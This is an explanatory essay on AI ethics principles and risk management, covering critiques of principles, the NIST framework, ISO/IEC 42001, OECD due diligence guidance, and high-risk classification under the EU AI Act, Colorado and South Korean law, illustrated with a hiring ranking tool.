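By 2019 the many lists of AI principles had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics, which had shaped medical training, policy and codes of conduct. Mittelstadt argues that the AI principles may have much less effect, because AI development lacks all four conditions that helped the principles work in medicine.

One condition is a shared aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. The vendor's managers answer to shareholders and its customer is the retailer, so nobody in the transaction has to put the applicant first. Mittelstadt responds to the objection that hospitals and drug companies also need money by arguing that strict regulation limits that pressure.

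Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals have led to new norms. Nazi experiments on prisoners prompted the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study prompted American research rules in the 1970s. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. They also may never see the effects of their decisions. For example, an engineer who changes how the ranking system treats career gaps will not meet the mothers who stop getting interviews as a result.

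In 2019, AI developers also had no methods as well established as medicine's for putting principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason directly from "do no harm", because hospital policies, ethics committees and precedents have already established what it requires in most situations. Researchers had devised ways of bringing values into software design, but had tried them mostly in universities, and Mittelstadt expected companies to drop them when they conflicted with profit.

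The last condition is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence, whereas a software engineer who breaks the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the field's largest professional bodies, can at most be expelled from the association, where membership is voluntary. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

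This explains well why it is easy to sign up to principles. The comparison is less convincing for uses of AI that other law already covered. American employers were legally liable for discriminatory hiring procedures decades before anyone published AI principles, and their liability did not depend on whether their software engineers were licensed. Mittelstadt accepts that some such law exists but calls its impact variable and limited in scope.

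Mittelstadt also wants to keep principles. Most of the paper's proposals would add something to them, such as independent audits, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and an ethics for whole companies instead of individual engineers.

### Seger's defence and what has changed since 2019

Seger (2022) defends principles but concedes that they give little specific guidance, and takes seriously the charge that companies publish them to fend off legislation. Seger argues that critics such as Mittelstadt have looked only at how principles serve as a starting point for detailed rules, which they do poorly. Principles also influence professional culture. "Do no harm" offers little specific guidance, but medical students repeat it because it shapes which problems they notice, and because a doctor who ignored it would lose the respect of colleagues.

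On this view, culture matters because rules never cover every decision and people follow rules more willingly when they believe in them. Seger's example is informed consent. A doctor who values patients' autonomy will make sure they understand their options, while one who thinks "doctor knows best" will do the minimum the rule requires. Similarly, an engineer who cares about fair hiring might investigate an odd pattern in the rankings that no test was designed to catch. Seger therefore recommends binding rules supported by principles.

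Both authors think principles are insufficient alone and want outside rules, but they differ over how much principles can shape a profession's culture. Medicine is weak evidence for Seger's view, because its principles took hold alongside licensing, ethics committees and malpractice law, and it is hard to tell which of these changed doctors' behaviour.

Events since 2019 have weakened Mittelstadt's premise about accountability more than his other premises. Authorities will be able to penalise companies under the AI Act and Colorado's new act once the duties on hiring tools take effect. But neither law requires a vendor to put applicants' interests first or its engineers to hold a licence.

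More methods are also available now. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that companies audit a system against their own declared principles before release, even though these principles are vague. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, proposed a method for the defence sector. But Mittelstadt found that proven methods were missing, and publishing a method does not prove that it works.

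### An experiment on a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading a code of ethics affects developers' choices. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM's code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

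Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios on topics such as user data, intellectual property and honesty to customers. Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. Participants could pick one of two actions or say they were unsure. In one scenario, they could download data to a personal drive and continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to download the data, as did six of the 56 who had not.

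The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals. They still found none after excluding two students who had barely looked at the code.

This is evidence against the idea that giving developers a code improves their decisions, but it has limits. With 78 people in the code group and 90 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants had only two actions to choose from, and they reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. The comparison group had just read that their new employer valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal. The result might have been different if that group had read nothing about ethics. The experiment also cannot rule out Seger's claim, which concerns the effect of principles on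 a profession over years. Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code and two that found no effect.

A more encouraging side result came from a scenario that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned recognising the story was willing to write such software, while some of the other students were. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so these students may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's point that professions learn from scandals they remember.

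### How companies apply their own principles

Field studies can show what happens when a company gives its staff principles and leaves them to decide how to apply them. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. Head office had issued a charter of principles including explainability, fairness and privacy. Each unit had to work out how to comply, and in 2024 head office was still developing a way to check compliance. Over a year, the researchers interviewed data scientists, product owners, lawyers and managers and reviewed documents about selected AI systems.

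They found that staff struggled to turn the principles into working practices, that approaches varied by region and function, and that responsibility for overseeing risks was inconsistent. If the retailer in the running example were organised like this, two of its subsidiaries could use the same applicant data and cite the same charter but choose different measures of fairness.

The study examines one company closely and does not test whether principles work. Five of its nine authors are from that company, the luxury group LVMH. LVMH chose which systems to examine, favouring high-risk or frequently used ones such as product recommendation and sales forecasting. The study also left out software from other suppliers, and the retailer's ranking tool came from such a supplier.

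There is less evidence from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used the word "ethics" or a variant of it, and 11 of those used it once. The articles from 2024 alone used "safe" and related words 687 times and "risk" 386 times. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

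If Seger is right that a shared vocabulary influences which problems developers notice, staff who hear mainly about safety may pay less attention to fair treatment. But Wilfley and colleagues studied public language, not how teams work, and an engineer can test a model for gender bias and call the work "safety".

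## How principles are turned into risk management

Risk management is the repeated process of identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring possible harms. It gives engineers a way to act on an instruction like "be fair", which is too vague to build from. They can list the ways a system might treat people unfairly, estimate how often each would happen, and reduce the worst of them. Several public bodies have published procedures for risk management, and the EU has made one a legal duty, but all of them require somebody to decide how much harm is tolerable.

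### The NIST framework

The best-known American procedure is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It starts from seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should do its job accurately and consistently (validity and reliability), avoid endangering people or property (safety), and withstand attacks and failures (security and resilience). Someone should answer for it and be open about it (accountability and transparency), and people should be able to understand how it works and what its output means (explainability and interpretability). It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest. For example, a tool that ranks people as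 potential supervisors is useless if it cannot tell who would be good at the job, even if it protects their data well.

NIST expects the characteristics of trustworthy AI to conflict. A vendor can test how much accuracy it would lose by collecting less personal data, but NIST says such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff".

The procedure has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks down into 72 outcomes. Organisations can choose among the outcomes and carry out the functions in any order, though most would set up govern first and then move to map.

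Under Govern, which concerns the organisation, the retailer would keep an inventory of its AI systems, make its executives responsible for decisions about risk, and plan for failures in software it buys. Under Map, which concerns one system and its setting, it would record what the ranking tool is for, whom it affects, and how likely and how large each good or bad effect would be. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to use the tool.

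Under the measure function, the retailer would choose metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and test the tool before and during use. It would write down any risk it could not measure and involve assessors who did not build the system. Under the manage function, it would decide whether to go ahead with the tool and rank the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. It could then mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It would also need a way to switch the tool off and a way for applicants to appeal.

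Some of these outcomes are much stricter than others. For safety, an organisation should demonstrate that residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, does not exceed its tolerance. For fairness, it should evaluate bias and document the results, so a retailer could achieve this outcome even if it found severe bias.

NIST also leaves organisations to set their own risk tolerance, which it defines as their readiness to bear risk in order to achieve their objectives. That definition makes sense for a company risking its own money, but in hiring, the retailer sets the tolerance while the applicants bear most of the harm. NIST does name an upper limit, saying that development and deployment should stop if, for example, severe harms are occurring. But the company decides whether it has reached that limit, and nobody can penalise it for continuing.

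The framework is changing. According to NIST, the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One category under the govern function concerns workforce diversity. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", where SI stands for super intelligence. The announcement still illustrates the draft with the same four functions.

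### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

NIST does not certify organisations that follow its framework. A company that wants a certificate can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrective procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

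The certificate covers how the organisation works, within a scope it has defined itself. It does not show that any particular product is accurate, fair or lawful, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. The vendor could hold a valid certificate and still sell a ranking tool that recommends women at 0.4 times the rate of men. The certificate gives the retailer decent evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible for investigating such a gap, but the retailer should still ask for the test results.

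### The OECD's six steps

The OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means looking for harm connected to one's business and dealing with it. The guidance applies the OECD's existing standards for multinational companies to AI, and is voluntary for companies. The retailer might follow its six steps like this:

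1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management systems: adopt a policy on AI in hiring and write its expectations into the contract with the vendor.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms: ask disabled applicants and recruiters what goes wrong, and check who gets shortlisted.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate them: stop using the score for jobs where it works badly.
4. Track implementation and results: check whether the shortlists changed.
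5. Communicate what it did: publish the findings.
6. Provide remedies or cooperate in them: reconsider people whom the tool wrongly rejected.

The NIST framework has no full equivalent of the last step. It covers appeals and recovery from incidents but includes little on remedying harm to a particular person. By the OECD's own assessment, other frameworks cover remediation and consultation with affected people less comprehensively.

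The guidance also covers more companies, with examples for those that supply data, hardware or finance, those that develop or operate AI systems, and those that only use them. Harm can therefore count even if no applicant ever notices it. The OECD mentions the workers who label training data, some of whom earn low wages and work with distressing material. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance.

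OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, called the guidance disappointing but useful. Its main complaint is that the guidance does not list the many harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, or give examples of them. It also objects that the text does not single out governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI, and it wanted the OECD to state openly where other standards fall short on consultation and remedy, which the text only implies. Petterson reports that the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD made a similar criticism, calling the approach "risk-agnostic".

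The complaint about missing harms matters most for step 2. A large vendor with a human rights team will know that career gaps can be a proxy for disability or motherhood, but a retailer using its first AI tool may not. The six steps will not help the retailer find a harm it has never heard of. The OECD planned to add use cases in an online tool during 2026, which could partly fill the gap, but a long official list might encourage companies to check only the listed harms.

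### Article 9 of the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a documented risk management process and keep reviewing it throughout the system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a retailer automatically rejecting everyone below a certain score. Before selling the system, they must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and after the sale they must take account of what monitoring reveals. They must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups.

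The duty covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information, so it probably does not cover the loss of recruiters' jobs.

Article 9 also sets the order in which safeguards apply. The vendor must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, "as far as technically feasible". For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate, such as flagging uncertain scores for a recruiter to check. It must then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A vendor that could fix a biased model therefore cannot just warn about the bias in the manual.

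After these steps, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not specify who makes the judgment. For hiring tools, the provider normally does its own conformity assessment, so in practice the provider judges first and an authority may disagree later.

### A risk register for the ranking system

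Companies usually record such judgements in a risk register, a table of possible harms with an estimate of each. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends using registers to bring technical risks to senior managers' attention. The register below covers one year at the retailer, with 10,000 applicants. All the numbers are invented, including the severity scores, which run from 1 to 10.

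| Harm | People exposed | Rate | Expected number harmed | Severity | Score | Rate after safeguards | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads a foreign diploma and ranks a suitable applicant too low | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 3 | 600 | 2% | 120 |
| The tool marks down a suitable applicant for a career gap due to disability | 500 | 20% | 100 | 5 | 500 | 5% | 125 |
| A leak exposes every applicant's data | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.5% | 200 |

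The score is the expected number of people harmed multiplied by severity. It gives the vendor a sensible order of work, with diplomas first, then career gaps, then data security. After safeguards, the total score falls from 1,500 to 445, and the data leak becomes the largest remaining risk.

The table doesn't show whether a total of 445 is acceptable. If the vendor had scored severity from 10 to 100 instead, the order would be the same and the total would be 4,450. A company could declare every score below 150 acceptable, but that cut-off would be meaningful only if the company had already decided how bad a score of 150 is. For the second row, this means deciding whether a retailer may wrongly turn down 25 disabled people a year.

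Even the ranking of the risks depends on value judgements. Raising the severity of disability discrimination from 5 to 7 moves it to first place, with 700 points. Multiplication also gives the same score to a 1% chance of exposing everyone's data and to exposing 100 people's data every year, although a company might reasonably fear the first much more.

This calculation also disadvantages small groups. Before safeguards, a suitable applicant with a disability-related gap was twice as likely to suffer an error as one with a foreign diploma, and the harm was worse, but foreign diplomas still ranked first because more people had them. Fry argues more broadly that the notion of risk carries assumptions about whose interests matter most and can exclude marginalised groups.

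### How much risk is acceptable

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines how a provider should decide when it has reduced risk enough. The Commission's draft of the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The EU's rules on medical devices used the same phrase, and in 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers consider costs. The standard later excluded economic considerations. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk. One published piece of advice was for manufacturers to keep any economic analysis in a separate document, so companies evidently still weighed costs but now had a reason to hide it.

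Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness borrowed from negligence law. It compares the likelihood and severity of harm with the cost of a precaution and the usefulness lost by taking it. For example, a speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent most road deaths but defeat the purpose of driving. To keep companies from abusing such comparisons, they suggest a standard from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company can generally refuse a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

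Suppose the vendor could spend €40,000 a year on better training data and cut the wrongful rejections for career gaps from 25 to 5. That is €2,000 for each rejection avoided, which would be hard to call grossly disproportionate to losing a job. Spending a further €400,000 on a second model might cut the number from 5 to 3, or €200,000 for each rejection avoided. The vendor could plausibly refuse to add the second model under ALARP. But a literal reading of Article 9 would require both measures, because both are technically feasible.

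For the final wording, the legislators took "as far as technically feasible" from the European Parliament and the limit to reasonably reducible risks from the Council, which represents national governments. They left out Parliament's requirement that residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable and its call to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this involvement essential, because neither engineers nor standards bodies have a mandate to decide how much discrimination society should accept. They also noted that companies would probably look to industry practice for the "state of the art". Google, under pressure from OpenAI, announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted.

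Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object that the EU promised trustworthy AI but then treated a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They call this a "simplistic conceptualization of trust", based on a review of research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI. In an earlier version, they warned that people may trust a system more or less than it deserves. Recruiters might rely on a poor ranking because it looks objective, while applicants distrust a good one because nobody consulted them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), they also criticised the draft Act for leaving the assessment to developers and recommended more public participation.

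One can accept this criticism and still think the Act's aim is reasonable. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, and a law can make products safer without changing how people feel about them. The criticism weakens the case for the label "trustworthy" more than the case for a duty to manage risk. But it exposes the same gap as before, which is that the company that profits from the system is the first to judge whether its risks are acceptable.

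*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes taking that judgement away from the company. Regulators would set a maximum probability for each type of harm, and developers of advanced AI that could harm whole societies would have to prove that the risk stays below it. The approach follows nuclear regulation, where designers of American reactors must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 10,000 for a widespread, significant rise in discrimination in areas such as hiring. Developers could support their case with tests of a model's behaviour, studies of its internal workings and evidence about its training, along with proof of good security, safety culture and emergency planning.

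This reverses the burden of proof and makes somebody publicly accountable for the threshold. But such small probabilities are hard to prove. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a vendor needs about 30,000 representative, independent test cases with no errors. That is possible for misread diplomas, but not for catastrophes caused by AI, because nobody can repeat the test on 30,000 societies. Wasil and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods for inspecting or mathematically verifying advanced models are immature. Their thresholds are only examples and don't specify a time period, and a regulator would have to justify the real ones.

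The idea works better for the ranking tool than for the systems it was designed for. An authority could set a maximum gap in error rates between disabled and other applicants, and the vendor could test for it. The authority would then make the value judgement that Article 9 initially leaves to the vendor.

### Whether rights can be traded

A more basic objection is that rights do not belong in such calculations at all, since a right protects each person from losing out merely because others gain more. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Nathalie Smuha have both argued for basing AI governance on human rights. In 2021, they and several colleagues criticised the draft AI Act's treatment of fundamental rights as too technocratic.

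If a new version of the tool stopped misreading diplomas but raised the number of disabled people wrongly marked down from 25 to 45, the register's diploma score would fall by 120 and its disability score would rise by 100. Total risk would fall, so an engineer minimising the total would release the new version. But better reading of diplomas would not justify the change to the 20 additional disabled people marked down. Article 9 partly guards against this by requiring the residual risk from each hazard, as well as the total, to be acceptable, but a provider could still judge both acceptable.

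Defenders of risk management can reply that rights law involves weighing too. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, lawmakers may limit most rights if the limit serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and proportionate, and leaves the essence of the right intact. EU employment law similarly allows a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages disabled people if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links "acceptable residual risk" to proportionality, precaution and ALARP, and proposes stricter safeguards for more severe or more uncertain risks.

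The reply refutes the claim that rights can never be weighed, but risk management and rights law still weigh different things. In risk management, proportionality mostly compares the burden on a company with the resulting reduction in risk. Rights law compares the harm to a person with the reason for it, and whoever causes the harm must show that no less harmful means would work. It also limits the use of cost as a justification. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer could not justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. Cost can still matter, since employers can refuse an adjustment for a disabled worker if it would be a disproportionate burden, but a vendor that relied on the €200,000 calculation alone would have a weak case.

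### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act is a clear test of whether the law can combine risk management with rights. It requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harms it could cause them. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national authority of the results.

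The retailer does not have to do any of this, because for hiring tools Article 27 covers only public bodies and private companies that provide public services. A public hospital that used the same software to rank nurses would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain with ten times as many applicants would not, even though applicants to both have the same right to equal treatment.

The assessment would be useful because the hospital would have to identify disabled applicants as an affected group and marking applicants down for career gaps as a specific harm, which the OECD's guidance does not do for it. The hospital would also know things the vendor does not, such as how closely its recruiters follow the ranking. However, the article does not require the hospital to consult disabled people. The Act's preamble only suggests that deployers could involve affected groups where appropriate.

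Article 27 requires the hospital to describe the harm, but not to show that its use of the tool is necessary or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Equality law may still forbid that use, and the Act separately requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Article 27 itself, though, would let the hospital report that it expects to wrongly reject 25 disabled nurses, explain how they can complain, and go ahead. Only the vendor has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, even though the hospital knows its own applicants and recruiters and the vendor does not.

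## How laws decide which AI systems are high-risk

Article 9 of the AI Act binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and Article 27 binds only some of the organisations that use them. A vendor therefore first has to work out whether its product is high-risk. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

### AI inside regulated products

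Annex I of the Act lists existing EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. Software that reads X-rays for signs of cancer will usually meet both conditions.

For most other products, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union narrowed in its July 2026 amendments. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. For example, a camera system that stops lift doors from closing on someone qualifies. The amendments exclude AI used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance, such as software that predicts where lift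 passengers are waiting. But energy-saving software would still qualify if a fault in it could interfere with the lift's brakes.

The amendments also took machinery largely out of the AI Act. The AI in a robot that moves pallets around the retailer's warehouse can still be high-risk, but few of the Act's provisions then apply to it. Instead, the Commission must add comparable requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

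### Listed uses and the exemption

The ranking tool is not part of any regulated product, so it can be high-risk only under the second route. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. A use not on the list is not high-risk under this route, however dangerous it is.

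Read literally, the list would cover a good deal of harmless office software. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a system that is meant to do any one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
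- prepare for an assessment that comes later

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work.

The provider decides whether its product is exempt. It must document its reasoning before the sale, share that documentation with authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Since the July 2026 amendments, providers still have to name the condition they rely on in the database entry, but they no longer have to summarise why it applies. A journalist looking up a hiring tool could learn that the vendor considers it a narrow procedural aid, but could not check the vendor's reasoning.

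### The ranking tool and a CV converter

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain these tests with practical examples. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months late. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. In December the Commission's page for the guidelines still had only the draft. The final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it.

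The ranking tool is clearly high-risk under the draft. It is on the list because its purpose is to filter applications and evaluate candidates. It doesn't meet the procedural condition for exemption because the Commission treats scoring or ranking as a value judgement that is likely to influence the outcome. It doesn't meet the preparatory condition either, because preparatory output has to be general background and a place in a ranking is a specific evaluation of a case. The tool also profiles applicants, which would rule out the exemption even if it met one of the conditions.

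In the Commission's view, whether the system is high-risk does not depend on whether the retailer's recruiters make every final decision, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Human involvement can only help to show that the system's own task is minor. This seems right for a tool that may rank some candidates so low that nobody reads their applications. Otherwise, almost any vendor could avoid the high-risk classification by adding a button for a recruiter to click.

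A harder case is a tool that converts CVs in many layouts into one standard form. It is arguably on the list, because it handles job applications, but it would probably be exempt. The Act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the draft accepts systems that change the format or presentation of data. The tool also doesn't profile anyone, as long as it makes no prediction or judgement about the applicant.

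Small additions could change that. If the converter also marked some passages as "useful" for the recruiter, the Commission would no longer consider its task narrow. A feature that estimates "leadership experience" from job titles looks like profiling. It is less clear how to classify summaries, because cutting a ten-page CV to five lines means deciding what matters, but a vendor could call it a change of presentation.

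When several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the draft treats them as one system, and a part that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. This rule is meant to stop vendors from splitting a ranking tool into exempt pieces, and it also covers AI agents that pass work to one another. So the converter is exempt when a recruiter reads its output, but probably high-risk when the same vendor sells it as the front end of the ranking tool. The draft gives less guidance when the retailer buys the two tools from different companies, because the converter is then a separate product but still feeds the ranking.

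Under the draft, a provider that meets one of the four conditions for exemption does not have to assess separately whether its system poses a significant risk. Suppose the converter has no field for foreign diplomas and silently drops them. Suitable applicants would lose interviews, much as they would if the ranking tool misread their diplomas, yet the converter could remain exempt because its task is procedural. The draft asks for a narrow reading, under which an exempt system should not materially influence the decision. But the vendor judges its own system by that reading, and it may not know about the missing diplomas.

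In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses a system to find departures from its earlier hiring patterns, which is the kind of quality check the third condition allows. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This counts as profiling, so the exemption does not apply, even though the system makes no judgement about the applicants.

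### When a general-purpose tool becomes a hiring tool

Many recruiters could paste CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best ten. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the draft, if these materials present a system as suitable for almost everything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose includes those uses. A provider cannot exclude them by forbidding them in the terms of service if its advertising shows a recruiter shortlisting candidates with the system.

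If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded hiring from a system's intended uses, responsibility can move to a retailer that uses it for hiring. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A supermarket chain that officially adopts a chatbot to rank job applicants could then have to do the testing and documentation it expected from a software vendor. This closes a loophole, but it puts the duties on a company that cannot inspect or retrain the model.

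The Commission reviews the list of uses every year and can add to it without new legislation, provided that the new uses fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. Addleshaw Goddard reports that in the first review, published on 22 May 2026, the Commission concluded that it was too early to change anything. The Commission did name systems to watch, including therapy chatbots and AI for developing malware. The latter fits none of the eight areas well, so adding it might require the full legislative process.

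### How many systems are high-risk

Nobody has counted how many AI systems are high-risk. To estimate the cost of its proposal, the Commission assumed in its 2021 impact assessment that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be. It did not base that range on a census of AI systems.

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 AI systems under the draft Act. The systems came from company functions such as marketing, accounting and human resources. The institute found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mostly in employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety.

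The 18% is hard to compare with the Commission's range because the sample covered business functions, was not random, and gave a niche tool with three customers the same weight as one that screens millions of people. The 40% is more informative because it shows that people who had studied the text closely could not apply it to ordinary business software. In an earlier survey of 113 European AI start-ups, in which appliedAI also took part, a third expected their systems to be high-risk. Founders may have been pessimistic, but they may also have met the same unclear cases.

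All these figures predate the final wording of Article 6(3) and the draft guidelines, which should settle some of the unclear cases. The CV converter, for example, would probably now be exempt. Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise since.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 act classified AI systems by the decisions they affected rather than by product. A system was high-risk if, when deployed, it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, someone obtained education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system was a substantial factor only if its output assisted in the decision and could change the result.

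The ranking tool would easily have qualified as high-risk under Colorado's law. The converter probably would not, because Colorado also exempted narrow procedural tasks. Colorado's law differed on the chatbot because its test depended on what a system did once deployed. If a recruiter used the chatbot to shortlist people, it would have met the definition however the provider advertised it. This approach creates uncertainty for developers, who may not know what their customers will do.

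The test never applied to anyone, because the legislature postponed the act and then replaced it before it took effect. The new law defines the technology more broadly in one respect, since it can cover software that does not infer anything, but it imposes lighter duties.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines an AI system as "high-impact" if it operates in a listed area and could significantly affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The listed areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, and evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening. The government can add areas by decree.

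| Law | Test | Ranking tool | CV converter used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Listed use, unless an exemption applies | High-risk | Probably exempt |
| Colorado, 2024 act (never applied) | Makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | High-risk | Probably exempt |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Listed area and a significant effect on life, safety or rights | Probably high-impact | Probably not high-impact |

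In South Korea the company must assess its own system first, as in the EU, but it can also ask the science ministry to confirm the result, which would help a small vendor with a borderline product. The Korean test can also take account of the converter's missing diplomas, because it depends on the effect on people's rights and not only on the type of task. But two reasonable officials could disagree about which effects are significant.

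### Thresholds for models

None of these tests works well for a general-purpose AI model, which has no specific purpose until someone builds on it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Capabilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers have relied on the amount of computation used to train the models.

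Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires safety disclosures from frontier developers, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 operations, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 10^26 for the same text.

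Compute has advantages as a test. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an authority can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. It is also a rule in the strict sense, since nobody has to weigh values to apply it.

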